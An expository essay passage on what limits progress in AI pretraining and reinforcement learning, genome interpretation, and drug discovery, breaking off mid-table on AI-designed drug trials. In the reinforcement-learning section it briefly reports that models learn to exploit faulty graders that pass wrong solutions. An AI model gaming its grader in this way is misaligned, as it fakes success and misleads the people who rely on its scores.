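Better text selection also helps. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year and trained small models on every pairing. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better training methods. They suspect that selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. If most progress does come from text and synthetic text turns out to be a poor replacement, pretraining progress would stall. Patel and Han did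 not test synthetic text and say they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

### Answers that a machine can check

In late 2024 and 2025, attention moved to a second stage of training that needs no new human text. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It scores each attempt against the others in its group:

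advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

One training method scores a model's attempts at a problem relative to one another. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training on such scores raised one model's results on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model was already pretrained when this training began, so the improvement cannot have come from more internet text.

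OpenAI's models show the same thing. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison that Anthropic, a rival, made from OpenAI's loss figures. The score in the last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
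| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses but very different scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 and o3 but scored lower. This comparison isolates the cause less well than the one between Gopher and Chinchilla, because several changes came at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more inference compute (computing power for running the trained model) all arrived within a few months.

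The new method depends on a scarce input: problems that the model solves only some of the time. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from them. As the model improves, it solves more of the problem set on every attempt, so someone has to supply harder problems. For longer work, such as fixing a fault in a large program, the model also needs an environment to practise in and a grader that can identify a correct solution.

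Graders are hard to get right. In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a popular programming test. It discarded 68 per cent of the problems, mostly because the tasks were unclear or the automatic tests could reject correct solutions. SWE-bench was made for testing models, but graders used in training can fail in the same way. They can also pass wrong solutions, and the model then learns to exploit the fault. DeepSeek used fixed rules, such as comparing final answers, partly because a model acting as grader is easier to exploit.

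Companies seem willing to pay for training environments. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Such spending plans suggest that environments are scarce, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled test. Epoch AI's evidence is indirect. Progress on three of its four measures of AI capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. According to Epoch AI, one possible reason is that companies had not been training models for such conditions.

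### What happened to the data wall

If human text had become the binding constraint, pretraining loss should have stopped or nearly stopped falling. Outsiders could not check this until 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the losses of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

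Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted a line with one bend, in February 2026. By that fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast, so it dropped further in the nine months to November than in the previous three years. The ratio depends on where one puts the bend and how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

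The 2020 scaling law gives a rough idea of how unusual both rates are, though it describes web text rather than code. If it held here, lowering a loss of 0.90 by 0.156 would take about 45 times as much compute. No company adds chips that quickly, so better methods or data must have caused much of the drop. The earlier rate would need only 1.6 times as much compute each year, much less than the industry was adding, so OpenAI's pretraining seems to have been doing badly before 2026.

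*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI resolved a problem of its own. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute all at once.

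Anthropic's loss curve is a useful check because Anthropic had access to the same public internet as OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. A worldwide shortage of text should have slowed both companies, so it probably did not cause OpenAI's flat years. But METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, though less clearly, and OpenAI's backlog cannot explain this speedup.

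Other explanations are possible. AI systems may have sped up the research itself. The companies may have found new text, made good synthetic text or used the old text better, and a loss curve doesn't show which of these happened. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would at least separate the effect of spending from that of better methods.

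The bend could also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample is small and that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov tested 19 openly available models on code, web text and other material in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and got similar results on each. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's private models.

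Pretraining had not stalled by late 2026, though many people had expected a data wall to stall it. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues could still be right, because it concerns the size of training sets and its range runs to 2032. If a company used synthetic text to get past the limit, the forecast of a shortage would be right even though pretraining had not stalled.

The faster fall in loss has not clearly made models improve faster. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, and that OpenAI's progress had shifted between this skill and prediction. That would fit the years when scores rose even though loss was flat. Ivanov's figures give a rough idea of how much each contributed in open models. At a fixed pretraining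 loss, these models' capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models.

### Why the stages overlap

A list of dates makes it look as if one limit ended before the next began, but each advance needed several others to be in place:

| Advance | Limit it eased | What else it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Chips and labelled pictures together | A network design from the 1980s |
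| Residual networks, 2015 | Depth | ImageNet, graphics processors, normalisation |
| Transformer, 2017 | Reading in order | Shortcuts and normalisation |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Compute | The transformer, text that needs no labels |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Dependence on more human text | A model already pretrained on human text |

Laboratories can also face different limits at the same time. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a page of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability trend became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suggests that the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. Someone looking only at the world's best model at each date would see two accelerations, though each company had one.

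Part of such an acceleration may be temporary. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on reinforcement learning, about a twentieth of what it spent on pretraining the underlying model. A company starting from that ratio can expand reinforcement learning 20-fold before it costs as much as pretraining, and after that the two have to share the same budget. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, this catching-up may have produced much of the recent speed-up, which would then be a one-time gain of less than a year's progress.

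The effects of better methods and more compute are the hardest to separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations one by one from small models, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. They found most of the remaining gain only by comparing recurrent networks with transformers at increasing sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest models, they explained a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

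Suppose that one method's loss falls as C^(−0.050) and another's as C^(−0.055) from the same starting point. If compute for the better method grows by a factor of k, compute for the worse one must grow by a factor of k^1.1 to reach the same loss, so the better method needs k^0.1 times less compute. That factor is about 1.6 when k is 100 and 10 when k is ten billion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a similar invented example, in which a technique saves 10 per cent in a small training run and makes a large one four times as efficient.

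Published rates of progress disagree because a gain measured at one model size may not hold at another. For small models, Patel and Han's two factors multiply to a 44-fold gain over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of three- to fourfold a year.

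Limits on compute and limits on ideas are also hard to tell apart. Patel and Han argue that research on model design contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because it kept training stable and within memory limits as models grew. On that view, the transformer would have been of little use with the compute available in 2012, and much of the compute that companies bought after 2020 would have been wasted if they had used it to train recurrent networks. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models could reject the one that matters most at full size, so a shortage of compute for experiments can look like a shortage of ideas.

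## Why did cheap genome sequencing not make genomes easy to interpret?

Genomics is a simpler case than deep learning, because sequencing became more than 100,000 times cheaper while the other inputs improved much more slowly. A human genome is about three billion letters long, and each letter stands for one of four chemical units (A, C, G or T). Sequencing a genome means reading those letters from a sample such as blood or saliva. A doctor usually also needs to know whether any of the letters explains a patient's illness.

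### What a genome costs

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government funder, has collected cost reports from its sequencing centres since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the whole series, from which these figures come:

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| January 2009 | $232,735 |
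| January 2011 | $20,963 |
| January 2015 | $3,970 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

The steepest drop in cost began in January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. Over the whole period, the cost of reading one letter of DNA fell about 880,000-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only 170,000-fold. The gap arose because short fragments are harder to fit together, so the centres had to read each position about 30 times instead of six.

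Prices have since fallen further. Ultima Genomics, which makes sequencing machines, cut its price from $100 to $80 a genome in about a year, according to The Scientist's *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*. The company announced a $60 genome in October 2026 (Ultima Genomics, 2026).

NHGRI's official cost figures include staff, chemicals, machines and the first stage of data processing, but not the work of finding the genetic differences that matter and interpreting them. Hospitals also need more accurate data than researchers do. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) was selling a clinical-grade genome for $599. If about $60 of that went on sequencing, free sequencing would cut the price by only 10 per cent, which is Amdahl's law applied to money instead of time. The comparison is rough because the two companies may not count the same costs.

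Elaine Mardis, a genome scientist, anticipated this in 2010, when NHGRI put the cost of sequencing a genome at about $30,000. She warned of a $1,000 genome that would need a $100,000 analysis. The $100,000 was a provocation, not an estimate, but she had a real problem in mind. At a meeting she helped organise, speakers described tracing patients' illnesses to their DNA. Each case had taken a team of molecular and computational biologists, geneticists, pathologists, doctors, counsellors and computer staff, and she could not see how hospitals would assemble such a team for every patient. Among other things, she called for better catalogues of normal human variation, more knowledge of what genes do, and software for the first sifting. Geneticists have since made progress on all three.

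### Sorting the variants

A **variant** is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference genome, the standard sequence used for comparison. One person's genome contains about 3.5 million variants, and some 600,000 of them are rare or new, according to *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation*. Nearly all are harmless. A laboratory looking for the cause of a child's seizures discards the variants that are common in healthy people, focuses on genes with a known link to seizures and, if possible, compares the child with both parents. A handful of variants may remain, and a trained person has to judge each one.

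Most laboratories judge genetic variants by guidelines that the Association for Molecular Pathology and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published in 2015. The guidelines list 28 kinds of evidence and sort variants into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90 per cent certain. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* reports that the committee that wrote the guidelines called this definition arbitrary. It also cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories used the five classes, but only 36 per cent applied the evidence criteria exactly as written.

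The original rules were a list of permitted combinations, such as one strong piece of evidence plus two supporting ones. Sean Tavtigian and colleagues noticed that the list behaves much like Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability, and turned it into a points system. Supporting evidence of harm earns 1 point, moderate evidence 2, strong evidence 4 and very strong evidence 8. Evidence that the variant is harmless earns negative points. The total gives

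odds that the variant is harmful = (1/9) × 350^(points/8)

Assuming a 10 per cent chance of harm at the start gives odds of 1/9. Very strong evidence multiplies the odds by 350, and each point roughly doubles them.

| Points | Probability of harm | Class |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.07 per cent | Benign |
| −2 | 2.5 per cent | Likely benign |
| 0 | 10 per cent | Uncertain |
| 3 | 50 per cent | Uncertain |
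| 5 | 81 per cent | Uncertain |
| 6 | 90 per cent | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 99.4 per cent | Pathogenic |

Geneticists disagree on some boundaries between categories. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes* classifies a variant with −1 point as likely benign, while *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* classifies it as uncertain.

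Damage to both copies of the gene CYP1B1 can cause glaucoma in infants. One variant changes a single DNA letter from C to A, which replaces the amino acid alanine with glutamate at position 237 of the protein. *Determining the Quality of Functional Evidence for Coding Variants in CYP1B1* gives this variant 4 points for the patients in whom doctors had found it, 1 for being rare in the general population and 1 for a computer prediction. The total of 6 is just enough to classify it as likely pathogenic. Without the prediction it would have 5, and the family would receive an uncertain result.

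The difference between 81 and 90 per cent is small, but it affects the patient's care. A doctor can act on a likely pathogenic variant, for instance by testing the patient's brothers and sisters for it, but is supposed to wait for more evidence before acting on an uncertain one.

### How many results stay uncertain

Geneticists call a variant in the middle class, with a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being harmful, a **variant of uncertain significance**. About a third of reports from tests that cover many genes include at least one, according to the ACMG statement *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026).

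Cheap sequencing is partly responsible for the number of uncertain results, because it lets laboratories test more genes. If each gene on a test has a 1 per cent chance of showing an uncertain variant, a test of ten genes produces an uncertain result for about 10 per cent of patients, a test of 40 genes for 33 per cent, and a test of 100 genes for 63 per cent. Testing more genes also leads to some additional diagnoses, but genes less strongly linked to a disease yield fewer diagnoses than the well-known ones and just as many uncertain results.

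Waiting for more patients often doesn't help. ClinVar, a public archive where laboratories share their classifications, held 4.5 million variants in July 2026. Mighton and colleagues report that 78 per cent of the variants there have each come from only one laboratory, which suggests that most of these have turned up in just one person. A second family with the same variant and disease would be valuable evidence, but may never appear.

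Uncertain results are also unevenly distributed. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) reviewed the records of 5,158 patients at two American medical centres and found that the number of uncertain variants relative to harmful ones could vary more than 14-fold. People whose ancestry is poorly represented in genetic databases get more uncertain results. Suppose that one in 200 people in a population carries a harmless variant. A database with 100,000 people from that population will contain about 500 carriers, so a laboratory can dismiss the variant. A database with only 200 people from that population has a 37 per cent chance of containing no carriers, in which case the variant will look suspiciously rare. Mighton and colleagues add that researchers have carried out fewer clinical studies in these populations, so evidence of harm is missing too.

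When laboratories reclassify uncertain variants, they move 75 to 95 per cent of them towards benign, so most of the effort goes into ruling out harmless variants. In the meantime, doctors who misread an uncertain result as a harmful one can hurt patients, for example through unnecessary surgery.

Some laboratories now split the class into low, middle and high groups. In a comparison of four laboratories that CAP Today summarises, variants in the high group were the most likely to change class. One laboratory leaves the low group out of its hereditary-cancer reports. The split adds no knowledge about any variant, but it stops doctors spending scarce time on the least promising ones. This matches Goldratt's advice to get the most out of a constraint before enlarging it.

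### Testing every change in a gene

A laboratory can also make the variants itself instead of waiting for patients who carry them. Findlay and colleagues (2018) did this in *Accurate classification of BRCA1 variants with saturation genome editing* for the most important parts of BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. They took human cells that cannot survive without a working copy of the gene, edited in nearly 4,000 different single-letter changes, one to a cell, and let the cells multiply. After 11 days they sequenced the surviving cells to see which changes remained. The harmless changes were still present, but those that broke the gene, about a fifth of the total, had largely disappeared.

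*Functional evaluation and clinical classification of BRCA2 variants* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for part of a second cancer gene. The team tested 6,959 of the 6,960 possible single-letter changes in the region that codes for the DNA-binding part of the protein. After combining the results with other evidence under the guidelines, they could place 91 per cent of these changes in a class other than uncertain.

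These experiments depend on cheap sequencing because counting thousands of kinds of cell in one dish requires reading a lot of DNA. Cheaper sequencing therefore helped relieve the limit on interpretation that it had exposed. But each gene needs its own experiment, and the gene must have an effect in cells that a laboratory can measure. BRCA1 is convenient to test because some cells die without it, but a gene whose loss affects hearing or the wiring of the brain is much harder to test in a dish.

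To decide how many points an assay's results are worth, researchers first test it on variants whose effects are already known and see how well it separates the harmful from the harmless. *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance* describes such an assay for a gene in which harmful variants cause tumours in the brain, kidneys and other organs. Its results are worth between −2 and +4 points. By the formula above, −2 points lower a variant's chance of being harmful from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent, which is enough to classify it as likely benign with no other evidence. The maximum of +4 raises the chance only to 68 per cent, which is still uncertain. Because the assay alone can't classify a variant as harmful, the team combined it with predictions from AlphaMissense, an AI model.

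### Why a good prediction counts for so little

Google DeepMind's 2023 model AlphaMissense scored all 71 million possible single-letter changes that swap one building block of a human protein for another. It classified 89 per cent of them as either likely harmful or likely harmless. No laboratory programme has covered nearly as many.

Later models address problems that AlphaMissense left open. AlphaMissense scores don't reliably show whether a damaged heart gene is worse for the patient than a damaged kidney gene. popEVE (2025) combines evolutionary evidence with data on living people to put all genes on one scale, so a doctor can rank a patient's variants by likely severity. Its developers applied it to about 31,000 patients with severe developmental disorders and found 123 candidate genes not previously linked to such disorders. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes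 up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how a change affects the activity of nearby genes, including changes in the roughly 98 per cent of the genome that does not code for protein. In 2026 Illumina's *Introducing SpliceAI2* presented a model of splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins a gene's message before using it. Illumina, which sells sequencing machines, reports that the model beat the alternatives on every measure tested.

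Computer predictions are available for nearly every variant, but some variants are still classed as uncertain, mainly because the scoring gives predictions little weight. The 2015 guidelines count them as supporting evidence, worth one point however many programs agree. One point raises the chance that a variant is harmful from 10 to 19 per cent. It changes the variant's class only when other evidence has already brought the total to five points, as in the CYP1B1 case.

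Caution is warranted because a program's predictions can be less reliable for real variants than in tests. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants, and nine out of ten variants the program flags as harmful really are. A flag then multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful by nine. A real variant starts at odds of one to nine, so a flag raises its chance of being harmful to only 50%.

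Adding points for a prediction can also count the same fact twice. The points formula treats each piece of evidence as independent, but some predictors learn partly from how rare a variant is in the population. In the CYP1B1 case, rarity had already earned a point, so if it also influenced the prediction, the true probability is below 90 per cent. A third difficulty is that a program can be accurate for one gene and poor for another. The software in *acmgscaler* (Badonyi and Marsh, 2025) converts scores from predictors and laboratory assays into guideline evidence, adjusting the conversion for each gene to the variants already known in it.

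This limit has begun to relax, and some laboratories now give a carefully calibrated prediction two or more points, as the CYP1B1 study did for several variants. But even if a prediction received four points, the weight of strong evidence, the variant would remain uncertain without other evidence.

A replacement for the 2015 guidelines could give predictive evidence much more weight. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had specialists at leading laboratories try a draft on 30 variants (*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*). One variant scored eight points on predictive evidence alone, and all 25 classifications of it were likely pathogenic. The draft is not yet for use on patients, according to ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator*, and ClinVar's *submission instructions* still exclude any classification based only on computer predictions.

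In the trial, at least 90 per cent of classifications agreed for 28 of the 30 variants when grouped into three broad classes (harmful, uncertain and harmless). The organisers had given everyone the same evidence, so this agreement shows that the rules are clear enough to follow, but not that the classifications are correct. If the draft becomes the standard, many variants could leave the uncertain class because of the rule change alone, without any new experiments. That would be progress only if the predictions are wrong rarely enough, because mistakes mean incorrect or missed diagnoses.

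### Passing on the answer

Reclassifying a variant helps a patient only if someone tells them about it. Suppose 100,000 people take a test that covers many genes, and 33,000 receive one uncertain variant each. If laboratories later reclassify a tenth of these, 3,300 people need a new report. At the rates Mighton and colleagues give, between 165 and 825 of them will learn that their variant looks more harmful than before, and the rest that it looks less harmful. The laboratory has to notice the change and reach the doctor who ordered the test, and the doctor has to find a patient who may have moved years ago.

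*Assessment of factors driving disparities in clinical uncertainty* compared patients' health records with the latest classifications in ClinVar and concluded that existing systems for returning new interpretations are deficient. A better assay or AI model makes this problem worse at first, because it produces more reclassifications to pass on.

Someone then has to explain the result. In the United States this is often a genetic counsellor, who usually needs a two-year master's degree, so the number of counsellors cannot grow nearly as fast as sequencing. Interpretation is also limited by what insurers will pay for. When Mardis wrote in 2010, they did not pay for whole-genome sequencing and analysis. They now do in many more cases, but normally only when a doctor has ordered the test, and nobody may have ordered a reanalysis of an old one.

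Patients and laboratories also differ on when to report uncertain variants. In an ACMG survey of 828 people, patients and patient advocates generally favoured reporting them in more situations than clinicians and laboratory staff did, although only 36 respondents were patients or advocates. More reporting would give families a chance to help determine whether a variant is harmful, for instance by having relatives tested, but it would also take more of counsellors' time.

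### Diagnosis, research and screening

For patients with a rare disease, interpretation was one of the next limits. The pilot of England's 100,000 Genomes Project, which reported in 2021, diagnosed about a quarter of its patients. Sequencing the others again in the same way would have diagnosed few of them, however little it cost. But some patients go undiagnosed because their illness has no single genetic cause, or because sequencing DNA in short fragments misses some kinds of variant. Machines that read longer stretches can find more of these variants but cost more, so sequencing is still the limit for some patients.

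More sequencing can also replace some interpretation. Each child has roughly 70 new variants that neither parent carries, and on average only about one of them changes a protein. If a child's disease comes from a new variant, sequencing both parents can therefore reduce a long list of candidates to one or two. Large databases of sequenced people can also help rule out variants. In the CYP1B1 study, one variant was so common in the population that its frequency alone was enough to classify it as benign. Cheap sequencing and costly analysis are therefore partly substitutes, though they are mostly complements, as Mardis's warning assumed.

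Population research can use genomes without determining whether a particular variant caused a particular person's illness. A researcher who wants to know which parts of the genome affect blood pressure compares hundreds of thousands of people and looks for variants that are more common in those with high readings. ClinVar does not accept such statistical associations and directs researchers to a separate database.

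This work needs many people with both DNA samples and health records. When NHGRI began its large studies of common diseases in 2015, the centres chose their topics partly by where tens or hundreds of thousands of samples were available, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio. This suggests that the next limit was samples, not interpretation. NHGRI's spending is consistent with this. In the year to August 2020, its centres produced about 136,000 times as much sequence as in the year to September 2002, on less than a third of the budget. If σ is below 1, spending on an input should fall as it becomes cheap, though other funders and companies were also taking over some of the work. Interpretation becomes a limit again later, when researchers want to know how a variant affects the body or to turn the finding into a drug.

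Variants are hardest to interpret when screening healthy people. The points formula starts from a 10 per cent chance that a variant is harmful, which may be reasonable for a suspicious variant in a sick patient. The chance is lower in someone with no symptoms and no family history. If it is 1 per cent, the six points that made the CYP1B1 variant likely pathogenic raise the probability to only 45 per cent. ACMG therefore advises laboratories to report uncertain variants to most patients with symptoms, but generally not to healthy people being screened.

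## Why did cheaper candidate drugs and materials not bring as many usable ones?

Drug companies had high hopes that cheap sequencing would reveal new **targets**, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. Several other steps in drug research also became far cheaper or faster after 1950. But the cost of each new drug rose almost continuously over the same decades.

### Eroom's law

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, counted the new drugs that won approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. They found that the number the industry got for the same research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Over that period, the cost of a new drug rose nearly 100-fold. They called this trend **Eroom's law**, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law (the steady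 doubling of transistors on a chip).

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, set this decline beside the improvements in the industry's tools:

| Step | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules one chemist can make in a year | About 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s |
| Speed of DNA sequencing | More than a billionfold since the 1970s |
| Working hours to find a protein's structure with X-rays | At least 1,000-fold fewer than 50 years earlier |
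| Cost of testing a library of molecules against a protein | Tenfold lower since the mid-1990s |

Munos (2009) found that drug companies' output had stayed essentially constant since 1950, with the FDA approving about 1,200 new drugs, or roughly 20 a year. Drugs per dollar fell because spending rose. Like the bicycle workshop that keeps buying faster saws when welding limits its output, the industry was spending more on steps that weren't the bottleneck.

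Scannell and colleagues offered four main explanations. First, old drugs remain available, so a new blood-pressure pill has to improve on every earlier one, and many of those are now very cheap. They compared this to a music business in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles' and all the Beatles' records were free. Second, regulators ask for more evidence after each scandal and seldom ask for less later. Third, companies that feared falling behind hired more people. Fourth, managers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening of compounds would improve the odds of success in clinical trials.

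Another popular explanation is that chemists have already found the easy drugs. Scannell and Bosley object that this argument is usually circular, because the main evidence that the remaining drugs are hard to find is that research has become less efficient.

The decline stopped around 2010, as Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). From 2017 to 2024 the FDA approved between 37 and 59 new drugs a year. The recovery seems to be due partly to better evidence about which targets matter in human disease, and partly to a shift towards rare diseases, where a new drug has fewer rivals. It is small compared with the earlier fall. The accounting firm Deloitte estimated that the largest drug companies spent an average of $1.2 billion per new drug in 2010 and $2.2 billion in 2024. After inflation, the cost rose by about 30 per cent, whereas under Eroom's law it would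 have tripled.

### Why a better test can beat a bigger screen

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would work in patients, and a laboratory test passes 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. If a company tests 10,000 candidates, 8 good ones and about 500 bad ones pass. If it tests 100,000, 80 good ones and about 5,000 bad ones pass. Each candidate that passes still has only a 1.6 per cent chance of working, and the company can't afford to try thousands of them in people.

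It could use the extra capacity to be choosier and keep only the highest scorers. How much this helps depends on the test's **predictive validity**, meaning how closely its ranking of the candidates matches the ranking that a later and more definitive test would give. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. In their model, scores and true quality both follow bell curves, so

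expected quality of a candidate = ρ × its test score

with both measured in standard deviations above the average. The best of 1,000 scores is typically 3.24 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85. Screening ten times as many candidates therefore raises the expected quality of the winner by 19 per cent. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 raises it by 25 per cent.

Now suppose the company takes only its top scorer into trials, and the drug will succeed if it is truly among the best 1 per cent of candidates. The model gives these chances of success:

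| Correlation ρ | 1,000 candidates screened | 10,000 candidates screened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| 0.2 | 4.4 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| 0.4 | 13 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 0.5 | 21 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 0.6 | 32 per cent | 49 per cent |

With a poor test (ρ = 0.1), screening ten times as many candidates barely raises the chance of success, while a slightly better test doubles it. When ρ is 0.4, the two improvements help about equally. But raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.6 helps as much as screening over half a million candidates instead of 1,000. Scannell and Bosley suggest that most people in drug research would consider a 0.1 change in ρ too small to distinguish from noise and a tenfold increase in screening a great advance.

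Adding tests is a poor way to make up for weak ones, because each test also rejects good candidates. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, researchers have to screen 14 candidates to find a good one using a single test with a correlation of 0.9, 33 using two tests at 0.7, and 70 using three at 0.6.

Predictive validity could explain Eroom's law, but none of this shows that it does. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the average test has become worse because the best tests led to good drugs, after which researchers had less need for them. An antibiotic that kills bacteria in a dish will often kill them in a patient too, so researchers found good antibiotics early. They then moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which results in mice have been a poor guide to results in patients.

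There is plenty of evidence that many current tests are weak. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, which confirmed the main finding of only six. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, nobody has found evidence that animal results in stroke carry over to patients, despite massive investment. It is much harder to establish whether tests were better in 1960. Companies rarely learn how closely a test's results truly correlate with results in patients, because candidates that fail the test are never tried in patients.

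Better predictors seem to help where researchers have found them. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success*, found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get through clinical trials if human genetics linked its target to the disease. Cheap sequencing helped supply that evidence, so it eventually raised the output of drug research by improving the choice of targets rather than supplying more of them. Ewart and colleagues (2022) tested 27 drugs on small chips lined with human liver cells. The chips flagged 87 per cent of the drugs that had damaged patients' livers after passing animal tests, and none of the safe ones.

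### What AlphaFold changed

Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes with almost the accuracy of experiments. Since 2022, a free database has offered more than 200 million predictions.

A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. They may have been more productive to begin with, but AlphaFold also helps directly by providing a rough model of the protein, without which X-ray data are hard to interpret. Prediction therefore partly complements experiment. It cannot yet fully replace it, because even confident predictions can be wrong in the details of the pocket where a drug has to bind.

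Wong and colleagues (2022) came close to directly testing whether protein shapes were what limited drug discovery. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold-enabled Molecular Docking Predictions for Antibiotic Discovery*, they used standard software to predict which of 218 antibacterial compounds would bind to which bacterial proteins, and checked the predictions for 12 proteins in the laboratory. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the software scored 0.48. It still did poorly when they replaced AlphaFold's shapes with ones from experiments. For that task, the limit was the software that judges how well a compound fits a protein, and perfect protein shapes would have helped little. Other proteins are easier, and when Lyu and colleagues (2024) searched for molecules that bind to each of two receptors in the brain, they found them at high rates with both AlphaFold's structures and experimental ones.

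Neither kind of structure reveals whether blocking the protein will make a patient better.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

New drugs go through three phases of trials. Phase I checks safety in a small group, phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and phase III checks the result in a larger group. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Meier, Markey and van Langen made a first count of trial results for Boston Consulting Group. ProMarket summarises their count, and BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports similar figures from the data company PitchBook.

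| | AI-designed drugs that succeeded | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 80–90 per cent | 40–65 per cent |
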